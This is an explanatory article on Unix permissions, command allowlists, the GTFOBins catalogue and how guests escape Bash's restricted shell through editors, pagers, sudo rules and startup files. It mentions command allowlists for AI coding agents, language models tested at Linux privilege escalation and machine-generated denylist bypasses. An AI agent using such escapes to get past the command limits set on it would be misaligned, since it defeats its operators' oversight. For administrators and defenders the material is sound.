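# Restricted shells, GTFOBins and the limits of allowing Unix commands by name

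## Shells, permissions and lists of allowed commands

Unix is a family of operating systems that began at Bell Labs around 1970. macOS descends from it, and Linux, which copies its design, runs most servers and many routers and storage devices. People control these systems largely by typing commands, so an administrator who wants to restrict a user to a few tasks often lists the commands that user may run. Such lists have a long record of failing. GTFOBins, a public catalogue, collects ordinary Unix programs with features that let a user do more than the administrator intended. Understanding how this happens requires some knowledge of the shell, the program that reads commands as text and starts other programs to carry them out, and of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what each running program may access.

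### From a typed line to a running program

Suppose a user called Ines types this at her terminal:

`sort -r $HOME/*.txt > /tmp/sorted`

She wants a new file containing the lines of all the text files in her home directory, sorted in reverse alphabetical order. GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the manual for the widely used shell Bash, lists the steps the shell follows. It first splits the line into words and operators. Spaces separate words unless the user quotes them, so a file name containing a space needs quotes. In her command, the words are `sort`, `-r`, `$HOME/*.txt` and `/tmp/sorted`, and the operator is `>`.

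Next, the shell performs expansions, replacing parts of the line with other text. It replaces `$HOME` with the path of Ines's home directory, `/home/ines`. The star matches any run of characters, so if the directory holds `march.txt` and `may.txt`, the shell replaces the pattern with both full names. It then handles the redirection, `>`, which sends a program's output to a file. The shell opens that file itself and removes the operator and the file's name from the line. It starts `sort` only after these steps.

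`sort` receives a list of strings when it starts. The first, numbered 0, is the name the shell called it by. The rest are its arguments: `-r`, `/home/ines/march.txt` and `/home/ines/may.txt`. An option is an argument that changes how the program works, and by convention it begins with a hyphen; `-r` makes `sort` reverse its order. The kernel passes the strings along without interpreting them. Each program's own code determines whether it follows the convention and what each letter means, so the letter that means "reverse" to one program may mean "recursive" to another. The dollar sign, the star and the `>` never reach `sort`, so anyone who judges a command by the typed line is judging different text from what the program receives.

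The shell also has to find the file that `sort` refers to. According to GNU's *Command Search and Execution*, Bash looks first for a function of that name, which is a series of commands defined inside the shell, and then for a built-in command, which the shell carries out itself without starting another program. If it finds neither, it searches PATH, a list of directories separated by colons, such as `/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin`. It checks the directories in order and runs the first file of that name that it has permission to execute. If there is none, Bash prints an error. If the name contains a slash, as in `/usr/bin/sort`, the shell skips the search and runs that file. What a bare command name runs therefore depends on settings that a user can normally change.

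Most commands are separate programs, but some are built into the shell. The standard example is `cd`, which changes the current directory. The manual page *chdir(I)* (1974), hosted by Typewritten Software, explains that `chdir`, the predecessor of `cd`, had to be built in because the shell creates a new process for each ordinary command. A separate program could change only its own directory, not the shell's.

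A process is a running program with its own memory and identifying number. Starting one takes two calls to the kernel. First, a process (the parent) calls fork to make a copy of itself (the child). The Linux manual page *fork(2)*, where 2 is the manual's section number, lists the few differences between them, beginning with the child's new number. The child then calls execve to replace its program with another. People often describe this step as "executing a new process", which *execve(2)* calls "highly misleading" because the process stays the same and only its program changes. The shell, as the parent, waits for the child to finish and collects a number that indicates success or failure.

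Any program, not just a shell, can make both calls, and many routinely do. For example, `man` starts a pager, such as `less`, to show the manual one screen at a time, and a build tool starts a compiler. Similarly, when a process calls execve on a script (a text file whose first line names an interpreter), the kernel starts the interpreter and gives it the script's name as an argument.

A new program receives its environment along with its arguments. The environment is a set of strings that conventionally have the form `name=value`. Environment variables include PATH, HOME, PAGER and EDITOR, the last two of which hold the user's preferred programs for displaying and editing text. A child process gets a copy of its parent's environment, as *environ(7)* explains, so a value that Ines sets and exports in her shell can reach a program several steps further down without appearing on any command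 line. The same page lists variables that alter how programs find their libraries, temporary files or language settings, and its bugs section begins, "Clearly there is a security risk here."

### One request to open a protected file

Now Ines types `cat /etc/shadow`. The program `cat` prints the contents of files, and `/etc/shadow` holds the encrypted passwords of the system's accounts. Regular users must not be able to read it, according to *shadow(5)*, "if password security is to be maintained". (Its neighbour `/etc/passwd`, despite the name, is a public file. It lists the accounts and, as Linux Audit's *File permissions of the /etc/shadow password file* notes, helps programs turn user numbers into names.)

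The kernel identifies users by number. Every account has a user ID. Suppose Ines has 1004. The all-powerful account, root, has 0. Each process also has user IDs, and each file has its owner's ID, a group ID and a set of permission bits. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, by Ritchie and Thompson (1978), who wrote Unix, describes nine bits that separately allow reading, writing and executing for the file's owner, other members of the group, and everybody else. Linux still uses this arrangement.

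Ines's shell runs with user ID 1004. It finds `cat` at `/usr/bin/cat` and forks, and the child starts out with copies of the shell's IDs. The child then calls execve. Root owns the file `/usr/bin/cat`, but this gives Ines nothing: the kernel checks that she may execute the file, and the process goes on as user 1004 with a new program inside it. (SUID programs, which carry a mark that makes them run with the rights of the file's owner, are the exception.)

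Next, `cat` makes a system call to open `/etc/shadow`. The kernel follows the path as described in *path_resolution(7)*, looking up `etc` in the root directory, `/`, and then `shadow` in `etc`. The process needs search permission on both directories, which the execute bit grants, and Ines has it. The kernel then compares the process's IDs with the file's. The file's owner is user 0 and the process runs as user 1004, so the owner's permission bits do not apply. Ines is not in the file's group either, so the kernel uses the bits for everyone else, and on a normally configured system these do not allow reading. The kernel returns an error and `cat` prints "Permission denied".

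The kernel applies only the first set of permission bits that matches the user, checking owner, then group, then others. So an owner who has turned off her own read bit cannot read the file, even if everybody else can.

The decision did not depend on the program being `cat`. Howells, in *Credentials in Linux*, describes the check as a calculation with three inputs: the process's credentials, the markings on the object it acts on, and the action. If Ines had tried to open the file in a text editor, or with a program she had written that morning, the inputs and the result would have been the same. An administrator may have put `cat` on a list of commands that Ines is allowed to use, but only the program that reads the list before starting `cat` enforces it. The ordinary permission check depends on which user the process runs as, not on whether somebody approved the program.

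A process with user ID 0 (root) may read and write any file, whatever its permission bits. Ritchie and Thompson justified this exemption with the example of programs that back up and restore the whole file system, but it applies to any program root runs. Linux has since divided root's power into separate capabilities. On Linux, even root cannot execute a file unless at least one of its execute bits is set.

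Some systems add a second layer of control on top of the permission bits. Howells describes SELinux and Smack as labelling every process and file and applying system-wide rules to those labels. These rules let an administrator treat two programs differently even when the same user runs both, but somebody has to write them.

According to *credentials(7)*, a child process made by fork gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs. Execve keeps those IDs unless the new program is SUID or SGID. So any program Ines's shell starts runs as Ines, and so does any program started from that one, to any depth. This is more serious with root, because any program a root process starts also has root's rights, without anyone having to grant them again.

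A child process also inherits its parent's open files, which by default stay open through execve. Because the kernel checks permission when a process opens a file, the child can go on reading a file that it could not have opened itself.

### Why people write lists of commands

User IDs are a coarse way to control access because they determine which files a person's processes may use, regardless of what the person logged in to do. An ordinary account like Ines's can run nearly every program on the machine and read every file that is open to everybody. An administrator often wants to give someone less access than that, or the same access plus one small part of root's power.

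Guest accounts are the oldest case of limiting users to certain commands. A visitor logs in to a shared machine to use one application, and restricted shell modes exist to keep the visitor from exploring the rest of the system. A file-transfer account is narrower still, since a supplier who delivers a batch of files every night has no reason to run anything else. Delegated administration gives a user extra rights for particular commands. For example, an operator needs root's rights to restart a web server, but the owner does not want to share root's password, so the sudo program runs the command as root if a rules file permits it. Makers of network appliances such as firewalls build them on Linux or another Unix and give the customer's staff a short set of configuration commands without access to the underlying system.

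AI agents that run shell commands are the newest case. A language model chooses the commands and a surrounding program runs them, often under the developer's own account, so they can read or change anything the developer can. Developers soon tire of approving every command, so agents let some run without approval.

An allowlist specifies what is permitted, and the system refuses everything else or sends it to a person for approval. A denylist specifies what to refuse or, in some cases, send for approval, and the system allows everything else. Older documents call allowlists "whitelists" and denylists "blacklists". *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US standards agency NIST, uses those names and adds a "graylist" for items that nobody has yet judged. One way to handle graylisted items is to prompt the user. NIST's glossary keeps the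 guide's definition under the newer name, *application allowlisting*.

When a program is mistakenly left off an allowlist, users who need it for legitimate work complain, whereas a program mistakenly left off a denylist stays available and quite possibly nobody notices. This is the usual argument for preferring allowlists. Sedgewick and colleagues make a version of it when they compare application allowlists with antivirus software, which blocks known bad programs and permits the rest. They judge that allowlists can be much more effective against previously unseen malware.

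Either kind of list also needs a way to identify the programs it names. Sedgewick and colleagues consider a file name too general to use alone, because an attacker can replace the file and keep the name. They consider a directory path weak unless only administrators can add or change files there. They put most trust in a digital signature combined with a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that a computer calculates from the file's contents. With both checks, an administrator can be fairly sure which file will start.

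Their guide is mainly about keeping foreign software off a machine. The guest, the supplier, the operator and the agent raise a different problem, because the programs on their lists came with the operating system, nobody has tampered with them, and the administrator chose them. The question in these cases is what a list of program names actually limits.

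## How GTFOBins classifies what ordinary programs can do

A list of allowed program names limits which programs a user can start directly. The user's further actions depend on those programs' features, which are often hard to guess from the names. GTFOBins records such features program by program. Its name combines "GTFO", a rude internet abbreviation for "get out", with "bins", short for binaries, or program files.

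Emilio Pinna and Andrea Cardaci founded GTFOBins. Its public repository dates from 21 May 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) cites the catalogue under the founders' surnames. Volunteers submit entries through GitHub. Pinna's profile there, epinna, begins with "Red teamer", a term for someone who plays the attacker in security tests.

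The maintainers describe GTFOBins as a curated list of programs for getting around "local security restrictions in misconfigured systems". Older copies of that description have "Unix binaries", while GitPedia's *GTFOBins.github.io* (2026) has "Unix-like executables", which suits a catalogue that also covers scripts.

A vulnerability report describes a mistake in a program's code and names the affected versions, and the developers normally resolve it by publishing a corrected one. A GTFOBins entry usually describes a feature that works as its developers intended. The pager `less` can run a shell command because people reading a long file wanted to do that without closing it, so its developers have nothing to correct. The weakness appears when an administrator misconfigures a system by giving `less` to somebody whose commands were supposed to be limited. The University of the Pacific's *Linux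 Post-Exploit Cheat Sheet* makes the same distinction when it introduces Traitor, a tool that tries most of the catalogue's techniques automatically, and calls those techniques "primarily misconfigurations, not exploits".

The line between features and bugs is not always clear. Some entries apply only to certain versions because developers later removed the feature. The network scanner `nmap`, for example, had an interactive mode with a shell escape only from version 2.02 to 5.21. GTFOBins also has an entry for `sysctl`, which reads and changes kernel settings. Versions before 4 would follow a path out of the settings directory and print other files, which looks much more like a bug than a feature.

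### Ten things a program can do for its user

Each GTFOBins entry is a small text file named after a program. Contributors must choose from a fixed set of eleven functions, which are the things a user can get the program to do, and give an example of each one they choose. They must also state the contexts in which each example works, meaning whose rights the program runs with. Ten of the functions describe abilities, and the eleventh, inherit, links one program to another.

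A program has the shell function if its user can start an interactive shell from it. Editors and pagers usually have it through a shell escape. Python and other general-purpose languages have it because they can start any program. Utilities such as `nice` and `env` exist only to start another program, `nice` with a different priority and `env` with different environment variables. A user who is allowed to run `nice` with any arguments can therefore run any program.

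The command function covers programs that can run single commands without giving the user a session. They often do this through a hook, a setting that names a program to run when something happens. The downloader `aria2c` can run a command when a download finishes, and the backup tool `restic` can run one to fetch its password. The catalogue marks hooks that hide the command's output as blind. A user can still change things through them but has to find another way to see the results.

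Two functions give a shell to somebody on another machine. In a reverse shell, a program on the target connects out to a waiting machine and attaches a shell to the connection. In a bind shell, the program opens a network port on the target, waits for a connection and attaches a shell to it. General networking tools such as `socat`, which joins two streams of data, can provide both functions, as can programming languages that can open network connections. The direction matters because firewalls often block incoming connections and allow outgoing ones.

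The "library load" category covers programs that load plug-ins as shared libraries, which are compiled code that a program loads into its own process while running. The web server `nginx` loads modules this way, the video converter `ffmpeg` loads audio effects, and `ssh-keygen` loads code for talking to smart cards. A user who can choose the library can run any code inside the program. Loading a library involves no execve call, so a monitor that only watches for newly started programs would miss it.

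`cat` and the editors have the file-read function because they are made to display text, but other programs have it because their error messages reveal what is in a file. The web server `apache2` lets its user choose a configuration file, and if the user names some other file, the server may print that file's first line in an error message. This can be enough to expose root's encrypted password, which is normally on the first line of `/etc/shadow`. `fping`, which checks whether machines respond, treats each line of a file as a machine's name and prints an error for it. The catalogue also marks examples that alter what they read, such as the one for `espeak`, a speech synthesiser that turns the file's text into phonemes.

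File write usually comes from an option that names an output file or a log, or from an editor's save command. It matters most when the program runs as root, because the list of accounts and the rules for sudo are files, and anyone who can rewrite them can become root.

Upload means sending local data to another machine, and download means fetching remote data. `curl` and `scp` are designed for this. `finger`, an old program for looking up users on other machines, can also do both, because its query can carry data out and the reply can carry data in. In some examples, the invoking shell opens the file instead of the listed program. This happens through redirection, according to a comment on the network tool `nc`. That shell has only the user's own rights, so running `nc` through sudo does not let the user write to a protected file this way, although the entry lists sudo as a context.

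GTFOBins uses "privilege escalation" narrowly, for programs that grant rights indirectly. `chmod` changes permission bits, `chown` changes a file's owner, and `setcap` attaches a Linux capability to a program file. When run as root, each can set up a second program to give the user root's power. The catalogue lists no use of these three for an ordinary user, who cannot make such changes to root's files.

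### Whose rights the program has

The catalogue has four contexts: unprivileged, sudo, SUID and capabilities. In the unprivileged context, the program runs with the user's own rights. The other three give it rights the user may lack. In the capabilities context, those rights are one or more of root's privileges, attached to the program file itself.

GTFOBins' *Functions*, a copy of an older page from the project, lists sudo, SUID and capabilities as functions, alongside shell and file read. This list mixes what a program can do with whose rights it uses to do it. The current arrangement separates the two, so one example of a file read can appear under several contexts.

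An example that works in one context may fail in another. For instance, many shells drop SUID privileges when they start, so the catalogue records whether a program runs commands directly or through the system's shell. For examples that rely on capabilities, contributors must name the ones needed. CAP_SETUID lets a process change its user ID. If an administrator has attached it to Python, a user can write a short program that changes its ID to 0 and starts a shell. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets a process ignore file permission bits, so a user can read any file on the machine with the compressor `gzip` if it has that capability.

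A shell started in the unprivileged context has only the user's own rights, so it doesn't help a user who already has a shell. It matters when an administrator has limited a user to a short list of commands, or when an AI agent has such a list.

### The entry for base64

`base64` converts data into letters, digits and a few symbols, so that email systems built for text can carry files such as pictures. It can also convert the text back. GTFOBins lists one function for it, file read, in the unprivileged, sudo and SUID contexts. The example encodes a file and pipes the result to a second copy of `base64`, which decodes it and outputs the original file.

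This entry puzzled several people in a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One asked whether the technique bypassed the permission bits, which it does not. If Ines runs `base64` on `/etc/shadow`, the kernel denies her access, as it did when she used `cat`. If she runs it on a file she is allowed to read, she gets the contents, as she would with `cat`. Here, `base64` only gets around a rule that blocks `cat` by name.

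Now suppose a sudo rule lets Ines run `base64` as root with any arguments, perhaps because someone once needed to encode a protected certificate. When she runs it on `/etc/shadow` through sudo, the kernel lets it open the file because it is running as root. The encoded text then passes to the second `base64`, which needs only Ines's own rights because it never opens the file. She now has the encrypted passwords of every account and can try to guess them on another machine.

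Every component worked as designed. `base64` encoded the file it was given, sudo followed its rule, and the kernel applied the usual exemption for root. The administrator meant to permit encoding, but the rule let the user read every file.

People in the discussion struggled to explain why anyone would write such a rule, but one of them described a real rule with worse effects. A support team had to record network traffic with `tcpdump`, and the administrators let the team run it through sudo with any arguments because the port and network interface changed from case to case. `tcpdump` can run a compressor on each finished recording, and the user chooses the compressor, so a user could name their own script and `tcpdump` would run it as root. Several recent Linux distributions use AppArmor, which applies system-wide rules to particular programs, to restrict `tcpdump` to a few known helper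 programs.

Another participant objected to the whole exercise, arguing that anybody who can run commands on a machine is already inside, that defenders should therefore focus on keeping attackers out, and that removing `cat` doesn't make a real system secure. Others replied that security works in layers. The objection is strong in the unprivileged context if the attacker can already run code of their own choosing. It doesn't cover the sudo and SUID contexts, where a person with legitimate access to an ordinary account gains root's rights, or users who start out with only a few commands.

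### Inherit links and the reach of an allowlist

The remaining function, inherit, records that one program gives its user the abilities of another. The entry for `man` links to `less` in this way because `man` shows its pages in a pager. Once `less` is open, Ines can use any of its commands, including those that open a different file, save text, or start an editor or a shell. The catalogue describes these abilities once, under `less`, and the entries for `man`, `git`, `journalctl` and many others point there.

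The links can form chains. `eb`, a tool for managing web applications on Amazon's cloud, has a command for showing logs that inherits from `journalctl`, the Linux log viewer. `journalctl` inherits from `less`, which inherits from the editor `vi` because `less` can open the displayed file for editing. An administrator who allows `eb` so that a colleague can read logs therefore also allows a text editor. Similarly, `pry` leads to `irb`, and `irb` to the Ruby language.

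Each arrow holds only under certain conditions. The entries for `eb` and `journalctl` list the unprivileged and sudo contexts but not SUID, so the chain from `eb` to `vi` exists only in those two contexts, even though `less` leads to `vi` in all three. A different program may also open if the user has changed PAGER, and some programs open a pager only if the text does not fit on the screen.

The reach of an allowlist is the set of programs a user can get to by starting from the listed ones and following these links, together with all the functions of those programs. The procedure for finding it begins with the listed programs and adds every program that any of them can start at the user's request. It then does the same for the newly added programs, and repeats until a round adds nothing new.

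Suppose Ines's allowlist contains `ls`, which lists the files in a directory, together with `cat` and `base64`. None of these normally starts another program, so the list's reach is just those three. She can read whatever files her user ID permits. The administrator then adds `man` so that she can look up how the other three work. `man` starts `less`, which can start a shell. The shell can start any program that Ines may execute, including compilers, network clients and scripting languages, so the list's reach is now the same as if there were no list.

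Ines still cannot read `/etc/shadow`, because its permission bits block her. The allowlist was supposed to restrict her more than file permissions do, but it no longer does. If the administrator had let her run `man` as root through sudo, the shell at the end of the chain would run as root, and the permission bits would not stop her either.

Once a list includes one program that leads to an unrestricted shell, removing other programs doesn't restrict the user any further. If the administrator deleted `ls`, `cat` and `base64`, Ines could still reach a shell through `man`. The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to how strict it is, and a reviewer who checks each name for obvious danger can easily miss `man`, which looks like the most harmless of the four.

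Denylists have the same problem in reverse, since blocking a command doesn't prevent an action that another program can perform. A participant in the Hacker News discussion had worked for a company that blocked `chmod`, so he got into the habit of changing permissions with a line of Python, which makes the same request to the kernel.

Following the arrows one program at a time can still underestimate what a user can do, because two programs together may do what neither can do alone. The build tool `cmake` carries out instructions in a file, and the catalogue's example for it begins by writing that file. If no other allowed program can write files, `cmake` might be limited to the build files already present. If the list also includes a program that can copy or save files to a location the user chooses, the user can supply her own instructions, including one to start a shell. To find everything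 a user can do, an administrator has to consider each new program in combination with all the others.

### How attackers and defenders use it

The repository's tags include both "redteam" and "blueteam", security slang for attackers and defenders. Both groups look up the same facts but use them differently.

According to Happe and colleagues, an attacker who has broken into an ordinary Linux account usually wants to become root. The attacker begins by running a script that collects details of the system's configuration, then has to match the results with known techniques. Web security has established testing guides, but Happe and colleagues found none for privilege escalation on Linux, so testers learn from public collections such as GTFOBins and from practice machines. Carleton College's *a list of linux vulnerability categories* tells students to look up any command that sudo lets a user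 run.

Software can also do the matching. The attack tool pwncat keeps a copy of the catalogue as a database and searches it for ways to read files, write files and gain rights through SUID programs and sudo rules. Language models may be able to find such weaknesses without the database. Happe and colleagues tested several models on purpose-built virtual machines, each with a single weakness that led to root. GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, exploited between 33% and 83% of the weaknesses, depending on how much guidance it received and how much help it had keeping track of its work, compared with 75% for human testers.

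A defender can run the same comparison before an attacker does. Doutre's *go gtfobins* presents a small tool that lists which catalogued programs a machine has and which functions they offer. The list becomes useful when checked against the machine's sudo rules, SUID files and any allowlists, where a match means that somebody has more power than the administrator probably intended. The list alone is not very informative, because nearly every Unix machine has a shell, a pager and an editor.

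Defenders also use the catalogue to recognise attacks in progress. It labels most functions with numbers from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used classification of attackers' behaviour, which helps analysts connect a suspicious command with a known technique. Linux can log every program that starts, with its arguments, and a detection rule can search the log for the published examples. But an attacker who rewrites an example may evade such a rule. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024) reports that at least 30 legitimate Linux applications can produce a reverse shell, and that tools exist to generate new variants. "Living off the land" usually means attacking a system with programs already present on it.

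SonarSource, a company that makes tools for checking code, has adapted the GTFOBins format to catalogue cases where an application starts a fixed program and an outsider can influence only the arguments. The outsider doesn't choose the program, but may still be able to use it for one of the functions GTFOBins lists.

### What the catalogue leaves open

GTFOBins does not record how common these misconfigurations are. Its entry for `base64` under sudo describes what a user could do if a sudo rule allowed the program, but it is not evidence that anyone has written such a rule. Stories like that of the support team with `tcpdump` show only that some administrators make this kind of mistake. Estimating the frequency would require a survey of real sudo rules and SUID files.

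Entries also differ greatly in seriousness. Python gives the user a complete programming language, while `espeak` can only render a file as phonemes. The catalogue focuses on what programs permit and includes little about prevention. One participant in the discussion wanted each example to include advice on defences, such as a pager's secure mode or the sudo setting that stops a program from starting others. Another replied that the dependable defence was to set permissions on the files themselves.

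A program's absence from GTFOBins means only that no volunteer has submitted an entry that the maintainers accepted, not that the program is safe. The program may have a dangerous option that nobody has noticed, gain one in its next version, or be too rare for anyone to have examined. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026), an experiment on denylists for AI agents, treats even its own machine-generated bypasses as a lower bound, because a generator finds only some of the bypasses that a given computer allows. An administrator who wants to put an unlisted program on an allowlist still has to check its manual for every option that names a file, a library or another program, and check again after each update.

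## A guest account in Bash's restricted shell

A restricted shell blocks some actions, such as changing directory or running a program by its full path. The administrator puts the permitted programs in one directory and sets PATH to that directory alone, so the directory serves as an allowlist. Bash still has a restricted mode, and several of its rules go back to a Bell Labs shell of the 1970s.

### Two shells with the same restriction

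Bell Labs' *PWB UNIX Edition 1 Section 1* (1977), part of the manual for an early version of Unix called the Programmer's Workbench (PWB/UNIX), describes `rsh`, the standard shell under a second name and with five restrictions. The user could not change directory, alter the list of directories that the shell searched for commands, put a slash in a command's name, send output to a file with `>` or `>>`, or use `next`, which gave the shell a new source of input. Bell Labs intended these rules to "lock a user into the login directory", limit the available commands and stop the user from creating or changing files directly.

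*Restricted Shells*, from the technical publisher O'Reilly, traces restricted mode to an undocumented feature of the Bourne shell in Version 7 Unix, which Bell Labs released in 1979. The two accounts concern different shells. The PWB shell extended the first Unix shell, whereas Stephen Bourne wrote the Version 7 shell from scratch to replace it. Restricted mode therefore appeared first in PWB/UNIX, with documentation, and then in Bourne's shell without any.

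In 1983, users of BSD, the University of California's version of Unix, were still working out what the restricted mode did. Goldfarb (1983), in *Does 4.1BSD have a restricted shell?*, told an online discussion group that the code was there but needed one more line to switch it on. Kalash replied that the `-r` option already switched it on, but made "an almost useless restricted shell" because the user could still change PATH. Goldfarb had assumed that the administrator would set PATH in a startup file, which lists commands the shell runs at login. Harris, who had looked through the Version 7 code, found every other rule in place and guessed that the startup file was supposed to make PATH read-only.

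By then, AT&T's own line of Unix had documented the mode again. Typewritten Software's *rsh(1)* (1980), a manual page from System III, lists four prohibitions, including one on changing PATH, and explains that the restrictions begin only after the startup file has run. Bell Labs had wished for something like this in the "bugs" section of the 1977 PWB page, so that an administrator could use the full shell to prepare a session and then restrict it.

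The shell also has to detect when it should run restricted. According to *Sv.2 suid bits* (jim, 1985), a System V shell ran restricted if argument 0, the name it was called by, contained the letter "r". When the kernel started a script, it passed the script's file name as argument 0, so any script with an "r" in its name ran restricted.

### The rules in Bash 5.3

Bash turns on restricted mode if it starts under the name `rbash` or with the option `-r` or `--restricted`. *The Restricted Shell*, in GNU's manual for Bash 5.3, lists fifteen restrictions. It does not give a reason for each, but most of the reasons follow from how a shell works.

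Restricted mode controls which program a name refers to. Bash rejects command names that contain a slash, because they bypass the search of PATH, and it doesn't let the user change PATH. It also blocks the options that let `hash` assign a name to a particular file and `command` search a standard set of directories instead of those in PATH.

The ban on output redirection covers `>`, `>>` and four related operators. The shell opens the output file, so limiting which programs a guest can run would not stop the guest from writing files this way. Bash can also write files by saving its history, the record of what the user typed. A guest could type the lines of a script and save them as history in a useful place. Restricted mode therefore prevents the guest from changing HISTFILE, the variable that names the history file, and rejects any file name containing a slash in the `history` command's arguments.

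Other rules keep the restricted shell in place. Bash disables the built-in `exec`, which would replace the shell with another program in the same process. The user also cannot turn off restricted mode, change SHELL (a variable that tells other programs which shell to start) or enable built-in commands that the administrator has disabled.

The ban on imported functions keeps code from outside the session from running before the restrictions begin. Bash can receive function definitions through its environment, and it looks for a function before it looks for a program. Without the ban, if the startup file ran `date`, an imported function called `date` would run instead. Bash also ignores shell options set through the environment and prevents changes to ENV and BASH_ENV, which name files that new shells run when they start. It does not load new built-in commands from shared libraries. The `.`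 command, which runs the contents of a file in the current shell, accepts only names without slashes and does not let the user choose the search path.

The last rule disables `cd`, but this restricts a guest less than it seems to, because the ban on slashes applies to command names, not arguments. A guest who may run `cat` can give it the full path of any file, and `cat` will print the file if the permission bits allow. O'Reilly's *System Security Features* describes a ban on "any pathnames with slashes" and adds that the shell will treat files outside the current directory as missing. O'Reilly's *Restricting Guest Users*, which reuses some of the same material, limits the ban to commands, as GNU does.

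Bash's restricted shell also doesn't prohibit input redirection, which feeds a file to a command. In *Restricted shell isn't!*, Schwartz (1989) retold from memory a story he tentatively attributed to Brian Kernighan of Bell Labs. In it, Kernighan and a colleague received a restricted account with an empty PATH and an empty, unwritable home directory. They used built-in commands to read `/etc/passwd` line by line and run each line as a command. The shell refused each line because it contained slashes, and printed the line in its error message. The file then still held encrypted passwords, and the two reportedly became root in under an hour. On modern systems the file no longer holds them, but a user with no permitted programs can still read public files this way.

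The list of rules grows as Bash changes. Stilwell's *Escaping Restricted Linux Shells*, published in 2012 by SANS, a security training organisation, gives a similar list without the rules on `history` and on the search path for `.`. As of June 2026, the development version of GNU's *The Restricted Shell* keeps the rules of Bash 5.3 and adds a warning about symbolic links, which are files that point to another path. Someone could use a link in the guest's working directory to get around the limits on writing. For example, `history` accepts the name `notes` because it has no slash, but if `notes` is a link to a file in another directory, Bash will write to that file.

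### What happens when the guest opens an editor

Suppose a research institute has an account called `guest` for visitors who need to read documents and write notes. The administrator makes `rbash` its login shell and creates a directory, `/usr/local/guest/bin`, with five programs: `ls`, `cat`, `date`, the word counter `wc` and the text editor `vi`. A startup file owned by root sets PATH to this directory and moves the session to `/srv/reading`, where the guest can read the documents but not change them. The guest saves notes in `/srv/notes`.

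A visitor called Marek logs in and tries a few commands.

| What Marek types | What happens |
|---|---|
| `cd /etc` | Bash refuses, because restricted mode disables `cd`. |
| `bash` | Bash finds no such program in the permitted directory. |
| `/usr/bin/bash` | Bash refuses the slash in the command name. |
| `PATH=/usr/bin` | Bash refuses to change PATH. |
| `ls > list.txt` | Bash refuses to redirect the output. |
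| `exec vi` | Bash refuses to replace itself. |
| `cat /etc/passwd` | `cat` prints the file, which everybody may read. |

So far the rules work as GNU describes them. Marek then opens `/srv/notes/marek.txt` in `vi`. The restricted shell finds the editor in the permitted directory, starts it and waits for it to finish.

`vi` has a shell escape, a command that opens a shell from inside the editor. By default it starts the program named in `SHELL`, which is `rbash` in this account, so Marek would only get a second restricted shell. But `vi` has its own shell setting, which the user can change. Stilwell describes how to do this with two editor commands, one to choose the ordinary shell and one to open it. Marek runs them and gets an unrestricted Bash shell.

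None of the rules stopped Marek, because the restricted shell did not start the new one. It checks only the lines it reads itself, and it was waiting while he typed into the editor. `vi` passed the path `/usr/bin/bash` directly to the kernel without searching PATH, and the slash rule did not apply to that request. The kernel checked whether the guest's user ID had permission to execute the file, as every user does.

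The new shell then started under the name `bash`, without the restricted option, so it did not turn on restricted mode. It inherited the value of PATH but not the rule against changing it. Restricted mode is a setting in the first shell's memory, and execve discards that memory when it loads a new program. The kernel records user IDs but not this setting.

He can now change directory, redirect output and run any program that ordinary users can. He still can't read `/etc/shadow`, and he returns to `rbash` when he closes the new shell and the editor.

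Some versions of System V tried to extend the restriction to shells started by other programs. *RSH(8)*, a manual page from the present-day Unix system Tribblix, describes a shell that reads the SHELL variable when it starts and becomes restricted if the variable names `rsh`. Nerenberg (1989), in *Restricted shell*, reported that System V Release 3 used this check to keep such shells restricted. The measure works only if the new program is a shell that makes the check. Nerenberg added that a user who could create an executable file could still get out by having a permitted program start it.

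Nerenberg concluded that the problem "isn't really rsh" but the wide range of things people can do with the standard Unix tools. Stilwell had a similar experience more than twenty years later. A systems engineer had set up a restricted shell for developers who needed to troubleshoot some servers, and challenged Stilwell to escape from it. Stilwell knew little about restricted shells beforehand but escaped in several ways.

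### Ways out that need no editor

Removing `vi` would close Marek's route, but an account with no shell escapes can still fail in four other ways.

The first involves the startup files, which Bash reads before it applies the restrictions. This order lets the administrator set PATH, but if the guest can edit one of these files, any commands the guest adds will run without restrictions at the next login. Making root the owner of the file does not fully protect it. As Bell Labs noted in the 1977 manual's page on `rm`, removing a file requires permission to write to its directory, not to the file. A guest with a writable home directory and a program that can delete or rename files could therefore replace root's startup file with another. The System III shell also ended the session if a startup file was interrupted, because the interruption could otherwise have left the user in an unrestricted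 shell.

Scripts provide another way out, because the restricted shell starts an unrestricted shell to run them. Bell Labs designed it this way so that an administrator could write scripts with the full power of the shell and give a guest a short menu of them. This is safe only if the guest cannot add scripts to the menu. Typewritten Software's page states that, in System III, the user must therefore not have permission both to write and to execute files in the same directory. In *Restricted shell*, Paul (1988) quoted a later version of the manual and remarked that the user could probably get around the restrictions through scripts.

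If the guest can write to a directory on PATH, the allowlist fails even without scripts. The guest can copy any program into that directory and run it by name, without a slash. Blocking `>` does not prevent this, because file-transfer programs can create files there and `tee`, which saves a copy of its input, can write a script. In a 1983 message, Goldfarb suggested setting PATH to the guest's home directory, which is risky because people can usually write to their home directories.

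Finally, some permitted programs choose a pager or editor by reading the variables PAGER, EDITOR or VISUAL. Restricted mode protects five variables, but not these three. If the administrator adds `man` to Marek's directory, Marek can set PAGER to the full path of a shell and open a manual page. Clearing the variable at login does not help, because he can set it again. The startup file would have to make it read-only, as Harris thought Version 7 administrators were meant to do with PATH.

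GNU acknowledges these problems. It calls restricted mode "only one component of a useful restricted environment" and gives several conditions for using it:

- PATH should lead to only a few commands that the administrator has verified, with particular attention to shell escapes.
- After login, the session should move to a directory that the guest cannot write to and that is not the home directory.
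- The restricted shell should not be allowed to run shell scripts.
- The startup procedure should clear variables such as VISUAL and PAGER.

The condition on scripts rules out the menu that Bell Labs had in mind. Marek's account meets the second condition but fails the first because of `vi`. An administrator who meets all four confines the guest mostly outside the shell, by choosing programs and setting file permissions. GNU notes that modern systems offer more secure methods, namely jails, zones and containers, in which the kernel limits what a group of processes can reach.

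### Restricted editors

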